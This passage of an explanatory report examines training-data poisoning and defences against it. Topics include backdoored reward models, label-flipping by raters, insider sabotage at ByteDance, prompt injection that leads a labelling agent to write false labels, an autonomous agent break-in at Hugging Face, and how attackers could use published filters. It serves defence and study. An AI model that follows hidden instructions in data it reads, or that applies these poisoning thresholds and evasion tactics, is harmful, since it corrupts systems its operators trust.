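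Mixing suspect data with clean data does not reliably remove the risk. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number, the reverse of the 250-document result, so dilution should help. But *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where dilution made the poisoning worse. One poisoned dataset had almost no effect alone, but when it made up 20% of a mixture with contrasting clean examples, the rate of harmful answers under a particular prompt rose from 7% to 16%. The clean examples lacked that prompt, so the model learned to associate the bad behaviour with it, which someone approving each dataset separately would have missed.

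### Model, version and instructions

If inspecting the data is unreliable, developers need to know how it was made. Cloud and colleagues, quoted by Live Science, suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine "the origins of models and training data". Gisler and colleagues think that tracking provenance and testing the teacher model directly may still work. Asking the teacher about owls is much easier than detecting its preference for owls in a list of numbers.

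For each file written by a model, a useful record gives the exact model version, any fine-tuning and the full instructions. In the owl experiment, the same version of the same model wrote both the owl data and the control data, and only the system prompt differed, so the model's name would not have been enough to tell them apart. Developers can also use the record to check whether the teacher and the planned student share a base model.

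*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a safety filter for chatbots, comes close to this. Of its 464,092 training rows, 5,300 contain text that the team generated with a language model. For 4,700 of those, it names the exact model and the compressed version used, and every row has a field for its source. By contrast, *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial purchasing, did not link its published examples to the old prompt templates and run records. A program can easily save such links when it generates the data, but they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

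Records should also cover models that score data without writing any. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student model only on its own outputs, each scored by another model. The student still picked up the scoring model's hidden trait.

Even a complete list of models would miss some cases. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' favourite animals by choosing which random numbers the training process ignored. No model had written those numbers. Their result is preliminary, but it suggests that records should include what developers left out and why.

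### A dataset with no known author

Suppose a company buys 50,000 questions and answers to fine-tune a customer service assistant. The supplier collected them from freelancers, who used whatever chatbot they liked and kept no notes. A signature on the files would not show which chatbots the freelancers used.

The company could search the answers for a hidden subject. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) convert each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, subtract the average for clean models' answers to the same question, and look for the topics closest to what remains. When they knew which model had written the data, the method found a related topic for 97% of the hidden preferences and wrongly flagged 7% of innocent topics. When they didn't know, it found one for 57% and wrongly flagged 11%. The test datasets were entirely poisoned,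 so a partly poisoned purchase would probably be harder to assess.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to recover prompts that reflect a hidden trait, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and blocks such traits without harming the student model's performance on its task. Both papers tested their methods on traits that researchers had planted, and neither method can identify who wrote the company's files.

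A more direct check is a trial run, in which the company could fine-tune one copy of its model on the purchased answers and another on answers it trusts, then compare the two. The trial has to match the real training closely, including the fine-tuning method, the other datasets and the system prompt. Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation students never mentioned owls without the usual system prompt, although measurements inside the models still showed the trait. Testers also have to ask the right questions. In Draganov and colleagues' audits, direct questioning raised suspicion about every model with a hidden preference that needed no trigger, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. It did much worse when the preference needed a trigger.

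The safest option may be to keep the questions, throw away the answers and have a known model write new answers under recorded instructions. This removes anything hidden in the old answers but not anything hidden in the questions, which Draganov and colleagues also altered in their trigger experiment. Replacing the answers makes less sense if the freelancers added expertise that the company's own model lacks.

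If the company uses the answers anyway, it should record the author as unknown rather than guess, and store the purchased answers separately so that it can later remove them and retrain. It can also require suppliers to log the model, version and instructions as they generate each file.

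## Staff, contractors and users who can change training data

The freelancers in that example handed over a finished file and never touched the company's systems. Other people change training data through their normal work or by using a product. Engineers can write to the storage, contractors rate a chatbot's answers, and users click buttons that create examples for the next version. Access control can limit all of them, but it works very differently for an engineer who has an administrator's password than for an unknown user clicking a feedback button.

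### The intern ByteDance dismissed

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of AI models. By October, social media posts claimed that the intern had disrupted 8,000 processors and caused up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance replied that such figures were "seriously exaggerated" and that its commercial projects, online business and large models were unaffected, according to *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024). The article's headline uses the $10 million figure from the posts.

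*田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes a notice to all staff in November 2024 in which ByteDance accused an intern of writing and altering code in June and July to attack a research project's training runs, out of anger at how the team divided its resources. ByteDance also sued the intern, whom The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) names as Tian Keyu, and the article puts the claim at 8 million yuan.

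The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract and rejected both ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for a public apology, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he also forfeited his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan includes those wages. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026.

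Tian admits part of what the company alleged. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, quotes a podcast from that October in which Tian said he had stopped or frozen another intern's programs by hand, about five times in about ten days, because that intern kept stopping other people's. He apologised to ByteDance but denied poisoning anything.

Within 13 hours, former colleagues published a much more serious account, which five of them signed. They allege that Tian sabotaged two projects from March to July 2024 and disguised the damage as random faults. He had not publicly responded to the details by mid-October.

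### Whether it was data poisoning

The undisputed facts amount to sabotage of training rather than data poisoning, because stopping a program does not alter data. Two of the disputed allegations come closer to poisoning.

One allegation concerns LlamaGen, an image generator that learned from captions after a language model called T5 had turned them into numbers. The colleagues say Tian mixed random noise into this material and rescaled it so that its overall size looked normal. The Huxiu article says the noise went into T5's parameters, but a later article on the same site, 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026), says it went into the stored numbers. Altering the stored numbers would be data poisoning in the plain sense, because LlamaGen trained on them directly. Altering T5 would corrupt the same data one step earlier. No court is known to have found that either happened.

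The second allegation concerns the order of the data. When many machines train one model, they shuffle the examples using a shared starting number, called a random seed, and each machine takes its own portion of the shuffled list. Tian allegedly replaced the seed with each machine's clock time in nanoseconds. The machines would then have shuffled the examples differently, so the model would have trained on some examples repeatedly and skipped others. The files would not have changed, so a hash check on the dataset would have passed. Developers therefore have to protect the code that reads the data as carefully as the data itself.

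According to the colleagues, someone noticed the altered code on one machine on 30 July 2024. The machine's login record listed only its owner and Tian, and the next day a colleague found attack scripts in Tian's personal directory. If this account is right, the login record helped to identify Tian in about a day, after months in which nobody knew there was a culprit.

### Controls on staff access

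Security agencies recommend most of the following controls. The ByteDance allegations, true or not, are a useful test of what each control could stop.

Least privilege means giving an account only the access its current task requires. Someone who trains a spam filter needs to read the labelled emails but rarely needs to change them. The colleagues say Tian used administrator rights to replace parts of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, on machines that others relied on. He could not have done so without those rights on other people's machines. But researchers constantly install and modify software, and they lose time if they have to ask permission. A reasonable compromise is to give each researcher full rights over their own environment and none over anyone else's.

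Separate storage areas keep new data away from data that is ready for training. A labeller can write to the first area, but only a program that copies approved files can write to the second, so data poisoned by a labeller can't go straight into a training run. Separation between teams also matters. LlamaGen allegedly relied on T5 material that Tian supplied, and its training recovered when its lead researcher downloaded a fresh copy from the internet.

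Separation of duties means that the person who changes data cannot also approve the change, edit the test set or manage the logs. For example, an employee who mislabels scams in the training data cannot hide the damage by editing the test set.

A company can also require a second person to approve every change before it takes effect. This blocks an employee acting alone or an intruder with one stolen password, but only if the data can't be changed any other way. The unsigned report *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award* alleges that Tian made his changes inside containers, the packaged software environments in which programs run, and that Git, the team's version-control system, did not track them. Even strict approval requirements for changes in Git would not have stopped those edits.

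Some storage systems prevent anyone, even administrators, from overwriting or deleting a file until a set date. Every correction is saved as a new version alongside the old one. An attacker can still add a poisoned version but cannot destroy the clean one, so the company can restore it.

Logs help investigators only if each entry is tied to a named person. If twelve labellers share one password, investigators can tell from the log that one of them made a change, but not which one. Personal accounts with a second login step, such as a code on a phone, make it much harder for labellers to blame someone else for their changes.

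Companies should remove permissions as soon as someone leaves or changes project. This stops former employees from using access that everyone else has forgotten. Tian said ByteDance withdrew his access quickly once it had found him out, and he could no longer open even the company's chat program. But closing an account does not stop programs its owner left behind. His former colleagues describe a hidden channel on a shared drive that ran any text placed there as a command. Whoever removes an account also has to look for its access keys, scheduled jobs and leftover scripts.

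### How many ratings a dishonest contractor needs

Contractors who rate answers usually have no access to storage and influence training only through their ratings. A rater sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. In the most common method, developers use these ratings to train a reward model, which predicts the answer people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls a malicious rater who can only reverse ratings "arguably the most realistic" attacker.

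Reward models are easy to corrupt. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) simulated an attacker who put a secret trigger in some prompts and marked the more harmful answer as better. A clean reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the answer people preferred 73% of the time. Poisoning 0.5% of the training set, or 212 conversations, cut accuracy on prompts with the trigger to about 40%, which is worse than guessing, so the trigger had partly reversed the model's preferences. The finished chatbot was harder to corrupt, and the backdoor generally needed about 5% poisoned data to survive the second stage of training.

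Attacks without a trigger can also require changing several per cent of the training data. *RLHFPoison* (2023) tested an attack meant to make a chatbot write longer answers, which cost more to produce. Reversing 1% of the ratings failed, and even an attacker who chose which ratings to reverse needed at least 3%.

An attacker who can add new comparisons has more freedom. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that 1,000 or 2,000 extra comparisons, depending on the dataset, were enough to make a reward model favour answers that mentioned a chosen name. When the researchers swapped the name for a similar one, the effect weakened by 24% on one dataset and 14% on the other, so the reward model had learned something about the name itself as well as the contexts in which it usually appears.

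If 212 conversations are 0.5% of the dataset, the whole dataset has about 42,400. Suppose 40 contractors each rate 1,060 of them. One dishonest contractor could corrupt the reward model by poisoning a fifth of their conversations, whereas poisoning 5% of the dataset would take the entire output of two contractors. Limiting how much any one person rates is therefore a defence that takes little effort.

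The percentages are not safe thresholds, though. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* also describes a method for modifying an existing attack so that it produces the same reward model with fewer reversed ratings.

### Spotting bad ratings

Honest raters disagree often enough that a dishonest one can go unnoticed. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that the rating task is difficult, experts are scarce and raters differ systematically. A company that dismissed everyone with unusual ratings would lose honest raters, quite possibly those who knew the subject best.

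Having three people rate each pair and taking the majority gives only limited protection against a dishonest rater. Suppose an honest rater picks the better answer 75% of the time. If one of the three raters is dishonest, the two honest ones will disagree in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of cases, and the dishonest rater will decide the result. If honest raters were right 95% of the time, that share would be 9.5%. Majority voting therefore works well for clear questions but poorly for matters of taste, and it triples the cost of rating. Hidden test questions with known answers catch careless contractors, but someone who cheats only when rating answers about one company's products can answer all of them correctly.

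Another defence looks for the ratings that would do the most damage if someone had reversed them. It applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the chatbot on ratings without a separate reward model. In a simplified version of DPO, let v be the difference between the numerical descriptions of the two answers, z a measure of how strongly the model already prefers the answer marked better, and β a constant that the developer chooses. A correct rating then pushes the model's parameters by

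β(1 − σ(z))v,

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Reversing the rating changes the push to −βσ(z)v. The difference between the two is always βv, whatever the model has learned so far. The developer can therefore calculate the possible damage from each rating before training begins, without knowing which ones an attacker chose.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses this property in two methods. One deletes the K ratings with the largest possible effect, and the other keeps them but gives them less weight. The paper proves a limit on how much any K reversed ratings can then distort training. The developer has to choose K, and can use access control to set a sensible value. If the company believes that at most one of its 40 contractors is dishonest, K is 1,060.

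Deleting that many ratings removes 2.5% of the data even if everyone is honest. The loss may be worse than it sounds, because the ratings with the largest effect compare very different answers and may be among the most informative.

For some tasks, developers can avoid human ratings. Sanderson and colleagues point out that a training method called GRPO can score answers with fixed rules, such as checking whether a maths solution is correct, which leaves no ratings to poison. This is a strong protection where it applies, but no fixed rule can determine whether a letter of condolence is tactful. It also makes the scoring program a target, since anyone who can edit the rules can reward wrong answers.

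### Users and the lesson of Tay

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had led it to post racist and abusive messages. The company said a coordinated group had exploited a vulnerability, but did not describe it. Some of Tay's worst posts only repeated what users had told it to repeat, which requires no learning. It remains unclear how much of the rest came from training on users' messages, though people often cite Tay as the classic case of data poisoning by users.

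Tay's more general weakness was that hostile messages could affect what it said to everyone before any employee had looked at them. Developers of today's large chatbots generally gather feedback, filter it, and use it to train a later version that they test before release. An attacker's feedback then has to get past several checks, and developers can go back to the old version if the new one turns out badly.

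User feedback is still a risk. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened other signals that had limited flattery. There was no attacker, and each user was probably giving an honest opinion. If ordinary feedback can change a model that much and pre-release tests don't stop it, a coordinated group might be able to do something similar.

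A company can't vet millions of users the way it vets employees, so it has to limit what each one can do. It can cap the number of examples it takes from each user, as Bursztein advises for Gmail. Suppose a company collects a million ratings and counts at most five from any account. An attacker who wants to supply 1% of them, or 10,000, needs 2,000 accounts. Criminals can buy or create that many, but accounts that are all new and all rate the same kind of answer are easier to notice than a single very active user. The company could also give new accounts less weight, although it would then learn less from new customers.

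### Software agents that hold credentials

As of 2026, companies also give AI agents access to training pipelines. An agent might collect files, correct labels and start training runs, so it needs credentials (passwords or digital keys) for the systems it uses. It can change thousands of labels in minutes, so a mistake or an attack can spread before anyone checks the changes.

Agents can also turn prompt injection into data poisoning. Suppose an agent labels emails for the spam filter, and a spammer sends one with hidden text telling it to mark everything from a certain sender as legitimate. If the agent follows the instruction and can write to the training set, it adds the false labels using its own access, so the spammer doesn't need any.

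No well-documented case of an agent poisoning its own company's training data has come to light, but an agent system has broken into an AI company from outside. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 break-in at the company, which hosts public AI models and datasets. An autonomous agent system carried out the whole intrusion and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that it had tampered with public models or datasets. An agent working inside a pipeline starts with the access that this intruder had to steal.

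The staff controls apply to agents with a few changes. Each agent needs its own account, because if it uses an engineer's, the log will attribute its actions to the engineer. Its credentials should cover one task and expire when the task ends. The log should record who started the agent, which model it ran on and what instructions it received. Companies should also be wary of letting one agent approve another's changes. Two agents built on the same model may both follow the same hidden instruction, so they offer much less protection than two people with separate judgement.

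### Five hundred labels changed overnight

Suppose the company's spam filter now trains on a file of 50,000 labelled emails. One Monday night, someone changes 500 labels from "spam" to "legitimate", and colleagues on a late shift make 60 honest corrections. On Thursday, customers complain about scams.

If there is no log but the company kept an earlier copy of the file, a program can compare the two versions and list the 560 changed rows within seconds. Investigators can see that 500 of the changes look suspicious, but anyone with write access could have made them. The file's modification time shows only when the latest change was made, and an administrator can reset it, as Tian's former colleagues allege he did. If there is no earlier copy, someone has to recheck all 50,000 emails, which takes about 139 hours at ten seconds each.

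A log that the culprit can edit may help or mislead investigators. If the culprit made 500 of the 560 changes to a file and deletes the log entries for them, investigators with an earlier copy of the data will find 560 changes in the file but only 60 in the log. They can then tell that someone tampered with the log and narrow the suspects to people who could edit it. But a more careful culprit would keep the entries and put a colleague's name on them. The log and the file would then agree, and the company might dismiss an innocent person.

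The company can protect the log by immediately sending each entry to a separate system that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones and is run by administrators who cannot edit the emails. Cryptography can make later tampering with the log visible. With the log, investigators learn that one account changed 500 labels between 2:10 and 2:25 a.m., and which computer it used. They can reverse those changes, keep the 60 honest corrections, and review everything else the account has done. Rechecking 500 emails takes less than an hour and a half. If the company also logs its training runs, investigators can tell which versions of the filter were trained on the altered file.

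The log identifies only the account, not the person using it. Login records, the second login step and a conversation with the account's owner may show who it was.

The log would also have been more useful if someone had acted on it before Thursday. The company could set an alarm for any account that changes more than 100 labels in an hour. That alarm would have gone off on Monday night, but an attacker could avoid it by changing five labels a day for 100 days.

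### When an authorised person approves poisoned data

Access control only checks whether someone has permission. An employee whose job is to approve training data can approve poisoned data, and the system will store, protect and record it correctly. This is the main objection to the controls described above, and it applies to all of them.

Requiring a second approver helps, but how much depends on which changes that person reads. If the 500 false labels arrive as a separate change, almost any email the reviewer opens will be an obvious scam marked as legitimate. If the culprit instead mixes them into a batch of 10,000 otherwise correct changes, 5% of the batch is false, and a reviewer who reads 20 at random has a 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% chance of seeing none of the false ones. Reading 60 cuts this to about 5%. If the batch contains only 50 false labels, a reviewer who reads 60 will still miss them all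 74% of the time. Smaller batches make review more effective but create more approval requests, which busy people tend to approve without reading.

The second person also has to recognise the problem, and nobody will object to a clean-label attack, in which every example looks correct, or to a list of numbers that carries a hidden preference. Two people can also conspire, though finding an accomplice is risky because a colleague who refuses may report the attempt.

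Deterrence could prevent some of the tampering that review misses, but it may not have worked in the ByteDance case. If the allegations are true, login records did not deter Tian, who tried to make his changes look like faults. Fear of discovery may also do little to deter people who believe they are doing the right thing. Tian, who says he did much less than alleged, described his actions as vigilante justice. The group behind Poison Fountain, whose members reportedly work for major US AI companies, may also believe it is doing the right thing. There is no evidence that any of them has tampered with an employer's training data, but people with those beliefs and that access might accept losing their jobs.

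## A training corpus documented in public

An authorised employee could approve poisoned data, so one remedy is to let people outside the organisation examine the data too. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit, does this for its Olmo 3 language models by publishing the training text, the software that selected it, the logs of the training runs and the finished models. Ai2 researcher Heineman (2026) calls such models "fully open". Developers of open-weight models release the parameters but usually not the data.

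Ai2 began publishing training data in August 2023 with a corpus of three trillion tokens, announced in *Ai2 Dolma* (Soldaini, 2023). *Dolma* (2024) describes how the institute built it. Publishing the data was unusual at the time. *OLMo* (2024) notes that developers often kept pretraining data private even when they released a model, and that their documentation was too thin for anyone to reproduce the work. The current corpus, Dolma 3, has 5.9 trillion tokens, and Ai2 (2025) says it has released all of them.

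### From 252.6 billion web documents to 3.15 billion

About three quarters of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report how many documents remained after each step:

| Step | What the software does | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Takes plain text from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, ending in December 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | Remove blocked, malformed or spammy pages and text that is not English | 38.8 billion |
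| Exact duplicates | Compares a hash of each document's text and removes copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near duplicates | Groups documents that are almost the same and keeps the most recently crawled one | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Cuts passages of 500 bytes or more that occur many times | 9.7 billion |
| Sampling | Sorts documents into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, drops the worst and repeats the best up to seven times | 3.15 billion |

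An outsider can use these details to work out how the pipeline would handle poisoned text. If someone pasted the same long text into thousands of pages, the pipeline would remove most of the copies. A planted comment of 40 words is well under 500 bytes, so it would escape the step that cuts repeated passages.

The near-duplicate step may even help an attacker. Suppose Common Crawl saved an article in 2022 and again in 2024, after someone had added a malicious comment. If the software treats the two versions as near duplicates, it keeps the later one, which contains the comment. Keeping the earliest copy would reduce this risk, but the model would then learn from older text.

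Academic PDFs supply another 14% of the tokens. Ai2 collected 238 million PDFs and kept 108 million after filtering. The rest is mostly code and mathematics, with a little text from a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Some of this material reached Ai2 through other people's datasets. For example, a set of scientific papers came from Proof-Pile-2, which had taken them from RedPajama. Ai2 would have inherited any poison added at either stage.

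After pretraining, Olmo 3 trains on 100 billion tokens of selected material, a stage Ai2 calls midtraining. Other language models wrote much of this text. For the datasets it created itself, Ai2 generally names the model, such as GPT-4.1 or Qwen3, and publishes materials for recreating the data, including prompts. A developer would need these records to investigate a hidden trait. Ai2 also explains many of its choices. For example, it compared 25 mathematics sources in 80 short training runs and kept five.

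### What a reader can reproduce

Anyone can download the filters, the deduplication software, and the cleaned pool of about nine trillion tokens from which Ai2 drew the final mix. Common Crawl is also public, so an outsider can run a page through the steps and see which one removes it. Nobody outside Meta could run this check on the Doppelgänger propaganda pages, which may have been in Llama 3.1's training data.

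Few people could afford to repeat the training. Training the first reasoning version of the larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Ai2 also offers a sample of about 150 billion tokens, which a university group could use to test a change to the filters.

Ettinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that the released data mixes are reconstructions of the training data rather than exact copies. The mixes list every document that contributed at least one token, so a model may have trained on only part of a listed document. An investigator could therefore blame a passage that was never used in training.

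The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page records that Ai2 has released the base model's training data and documented its use. This outside check confirms that the files are available, but not that the model was trained on exactly those files. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that testing a model can neither reliably confirm nor refute that it was trained on a particular record, so readers have to rely on Ai2's own account.

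### Datasheets and bills of materials

Most datasets come with far less documentation. The best-known template is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, based on the sheets that accompany electronic components. Dataset makers answer written questions about why they created the data, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and who will maintain it. Several of the questions are useful against poisoning, although Gebru and colleagues were more concerned with bias and misuse:

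| Subject | Question, in short | Use against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Does the dataset depend on outside resources, and will they stay the same? | Warns users that someone could replace the images behind a list of web addresses |
| Collection | Who collected the data, how and when? | Narrows down how poison could have got in |
| Labelling | Did the makers keep the raw data? | Lets investigators compare it with the labelled version |
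| Maintenance | Do the makers check contributions and support older versions? | Shows whether there is a clean version to return to |

Gebru and colleagues wanted people to write datasheets by hand, because the effort would make them think about their choices. They did not intend datasheets to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains. Even a datasheet written honestly could describe a million web pages and miss 250 poisoned ones.

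In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) found that the usual documentation templates leave out security and proposed adding a section on it. This seems sensible, but the people filling it in would need to know what to write. Appel cites an interview study in which 24% of machine learning practitioners had not heard of any of four common types of attack, including poisoning.

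A bill of materials is a list of a product's components in a form that software can read. Companies use these lists to find out which of their programs contain a faulty piece of code. In May 2026, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published minimum contents for an AI version, which ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents on behalf of the French agency. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) lists ten items for each dataset:

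- its name, description, content and identifier
- a hash of the dataset file
- its provenance, including how people collected, cleaned and labelled it
- its statistical properties, sensitivity and licence
- the software and any earlier datasets used to make it

The list is voluntary, and the group warns that a bill of materials does not provide enough security by itself. Its main advantage is that if someone discovers poison in a public dataset, a company with complete bills of materials can quickly find every model that used it. But the list describes whole datasets, so a single hash for Dolma 3 would not show which of its billions of documents had changed.

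### How complete the documents are

These templates help only if people fill them in. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, used a language model to look for 30 standard items of information in 602 papers about datasets, most of them popular. People checked the results for 102 of the papers. On average, the papers covered 64% of the items. Almost all named the dataset's creators and more than 90% discussed its limitations, but fewer than a quarter said when the data was collected. Without this information, a user who hears about an attack can't tell whether the data was collected before it.

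NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, made a machine-readable file of such information mandatory for dataset submissions in 2026. Researchers will probably fill in more of the fields as a result, but their answers may not be useful.

Many people download a dataset without reading the paper that describes it. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first published in 2023) examined the download pages of 100 popular datasets. Only 53% described how the data was collected, 39% how it was processed, and 19% when it was collected. None listed errors discovered after release or explained what happened to older versions, and users would need both kinds of information if someone found poisoned data.

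Models are no better documented. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a standard tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. Only 39% named a dataset. Almost every model had text in the description field, but only 211 (0.22%) had more than placeholder text.

The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, which makes the documentation look better than it is. No model scored below 46.6, because the tool could always fill in technical fields such as the model's name and version. However, the tool may also have missed some information. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe, and Erfan and colleagues accept that its extraction method may have affected the results.

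### Tracing a false claim about smoke alarms

Suppose a fully open chatbot falsely tells a user that smoke alarms from a company called Halden never need new batteries, and the developers want to know where the claim came from. They could use OLMoTrace, which finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for Ai2's previous models, OLMo 2. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

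This speed depends on an index that the developers prepare in advance. The index takes the text starting from every position in the training data and puts all of these starting points in alphabetical order. To look up a phrase, the software goes to the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes before or after that point, and discards the other half. It repeats this until it finds the phrase. A list of 4.6 trillion entries takes only

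log₂(4.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 42

such steps. The tool does this from each position in the answer and keeps the longest matches.

Most matches are common phrases such as "you should check the", so the tool then selects the most distinctive ones. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each phrase:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where p₁ is the share of all training tokens that are the same as the phrase's first token, and so on. Long phrases with unusual words get the lowest scores, and the tool keeps those. An average answer of 458 tokens yields 23 phrases. For each one, the tool retrieves up to ten documents, and for most web documents the user can see the original address.

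The investigation might then go as follows:

1. The tool finds the sentence about Halden in a comment below an article on home safety.
2. Because the tool shows at most ten documents per phrase, the developers search the full index. They find the sentence on 300 pages, always in the comments.
3. They run those pages through the filters again. All 300 passed because the articles were well written. The developers look for other pages with recent comments that mention Halden in different words.
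4. They delete the comments from the pool and from every later dataset that used it. In Dolma 3, for example, some of the best web pages appear again in midtraining.
5. They list the models that trained on the comments.

The last step is easy if the developers have recorded which data went into each model. Ai2's report lists 14 finished Olmo 3 models, including the 3.1 versions. Poison in the pretraining data of both sizes would affect all 14. Only two would be affected if the poison were found only in the final training data for the Instruct models, which give short, direct answers. The larger model trained on about 5.5 trillion of the full 5.9 trillion tokens, so the two sizes need separate checks. Ai2's list can't include models that other people have made from Olmo 3, so Ai2 would have to warn those people publicly.

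### What text matching can miss

A training document that matches a model's answer did not necessarily cause that answer. In an announcement quoted in Willison's *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025), Ai2 promises that users can trace a model's reasoning "back to the data and training decisions that produced them". Liu and colleagues, however, warn against treating matching documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it.

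Ai2's data supports the cautious view. Before the final midtraining run, the Olmo 3 team searched for test questions that had leaked into the data, because a model that has seen the questions can get a misleadingly high score. They found complete copies of some tests, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When Ettinger and colleagues compared training runs with and without the leaked material, the model did better on GSM8K without it, probably because the leaked questions had a different format from the test. On some other tests, removing the leaked questions did lower the scores. Training a model with and without the suspect text is therefore much better evidence of the text's effect than finding a match, but it takes far more compute.

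Exact matching also misses text that someone has reworded. A programmer, for example, can rename every variable without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code altered this way. It scored tools by how near the top of the results the true source appeared, with 100% meaning always first. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share. Someone who rewrote the Halden comment 300 times would cause the same problem.

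A backdoor is even harder to trace because the trigger is in the user's prompt, and OLMoTrace searches only for text from the answer. If the answer is random gibberish, there may be no match, so investigators also have to search the training data for unusual words from the prompt. When a preference is passed on through lists of numbers, no sentence in the data states it. If the chatbot found the Halden claim through live search, the claim may not be in the training data. Finding no match is therefore weak evidence that the data is clean.

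### Removing the text does not repair the model

Deleting the 300 comments protects only future models, because the current chatbot has already learned from them and will keep making the claim. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* warns that developers may have to retrain a model from scratch.

The cost of retraining depends heavily on the stage at which the poison entered. If it was in the pretraining data, Ai2 would have to repeat most of the 56 days. If it was only in the midtraining data, Ai2 could restart from the version saved just before that stage and repeat about 11.5 days of work for roughly $565,000.

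Versions saved during pretraining would not help much. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random through the data, the model would, on average, train on the first one 0.4% (1/251) of the way through the run. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that would be on the first day.

The developers would probably try something cheaper first, such as blocking the answer or training the model on correct statements about Halden. This may be enough for one false claim they can test for, but it is riskier with a backdoor, because they may not know all the words that trigger it.

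### Should developers publish their filters?

Publishing filters lets attackers test poison before they plant it. Graf and colleagues assumed that attackers would do so. The main gain would come from choosing better pages. An attacker who ran the filters first and posted only on pages that passed could get 250 comments into the training data by posting not 6,300 but about

250 ÷ 0.719 ≈ 350,

since 71.9% of comments survive text extraction. Moderators and gaps in the crawl would raise both numbers.

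Publishing the data helps attackers too, because they can search each new release to see which of their comments got in. It also exposes private information and copyrighted text, which Liu and colleagues note their tool makes easier to find.

Keeping filters secret offers limited protection. Ai2's filters closely follow those of DCLM, an earlier open project, and private pipelines may well use similar ones. An attacker could therefore use the public filters as a rough guide to a private pipeline.

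In return, outsiders can find and measure weaknesses. Graf and colleagues could calculate their survival rates only because Ai2 had published its filters. Four of the five researchers had also worked on Olmo 3, so the inspection was not fully independent, but anyone else can repeat it with the same tools.

Closed developers offer nothing comparable. According to *Dolma*, commercial developers rarely give details of their training data, although European law now requires them to publish a summary. Someone who got the Halden claim from a closed chatbot could report it, but could not search the training data or find out which other models had learned the claim. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether the company had investigated thoroughly or just blocked that one answer.

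The case for publishing general filters is strong. They were designed to remove junk, not to catch poison, so hiding them protects little. Publishing the details of checks aimed at attackers is riskier. If a developer sets an alarm for any product that suddenly appears in hundreds of new comments, attackers could use a published threshold to work out how many comments they can safely post. Developers could keep such details private and let independent auditors examine them.

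## A dataset sealed with hashes and signatures

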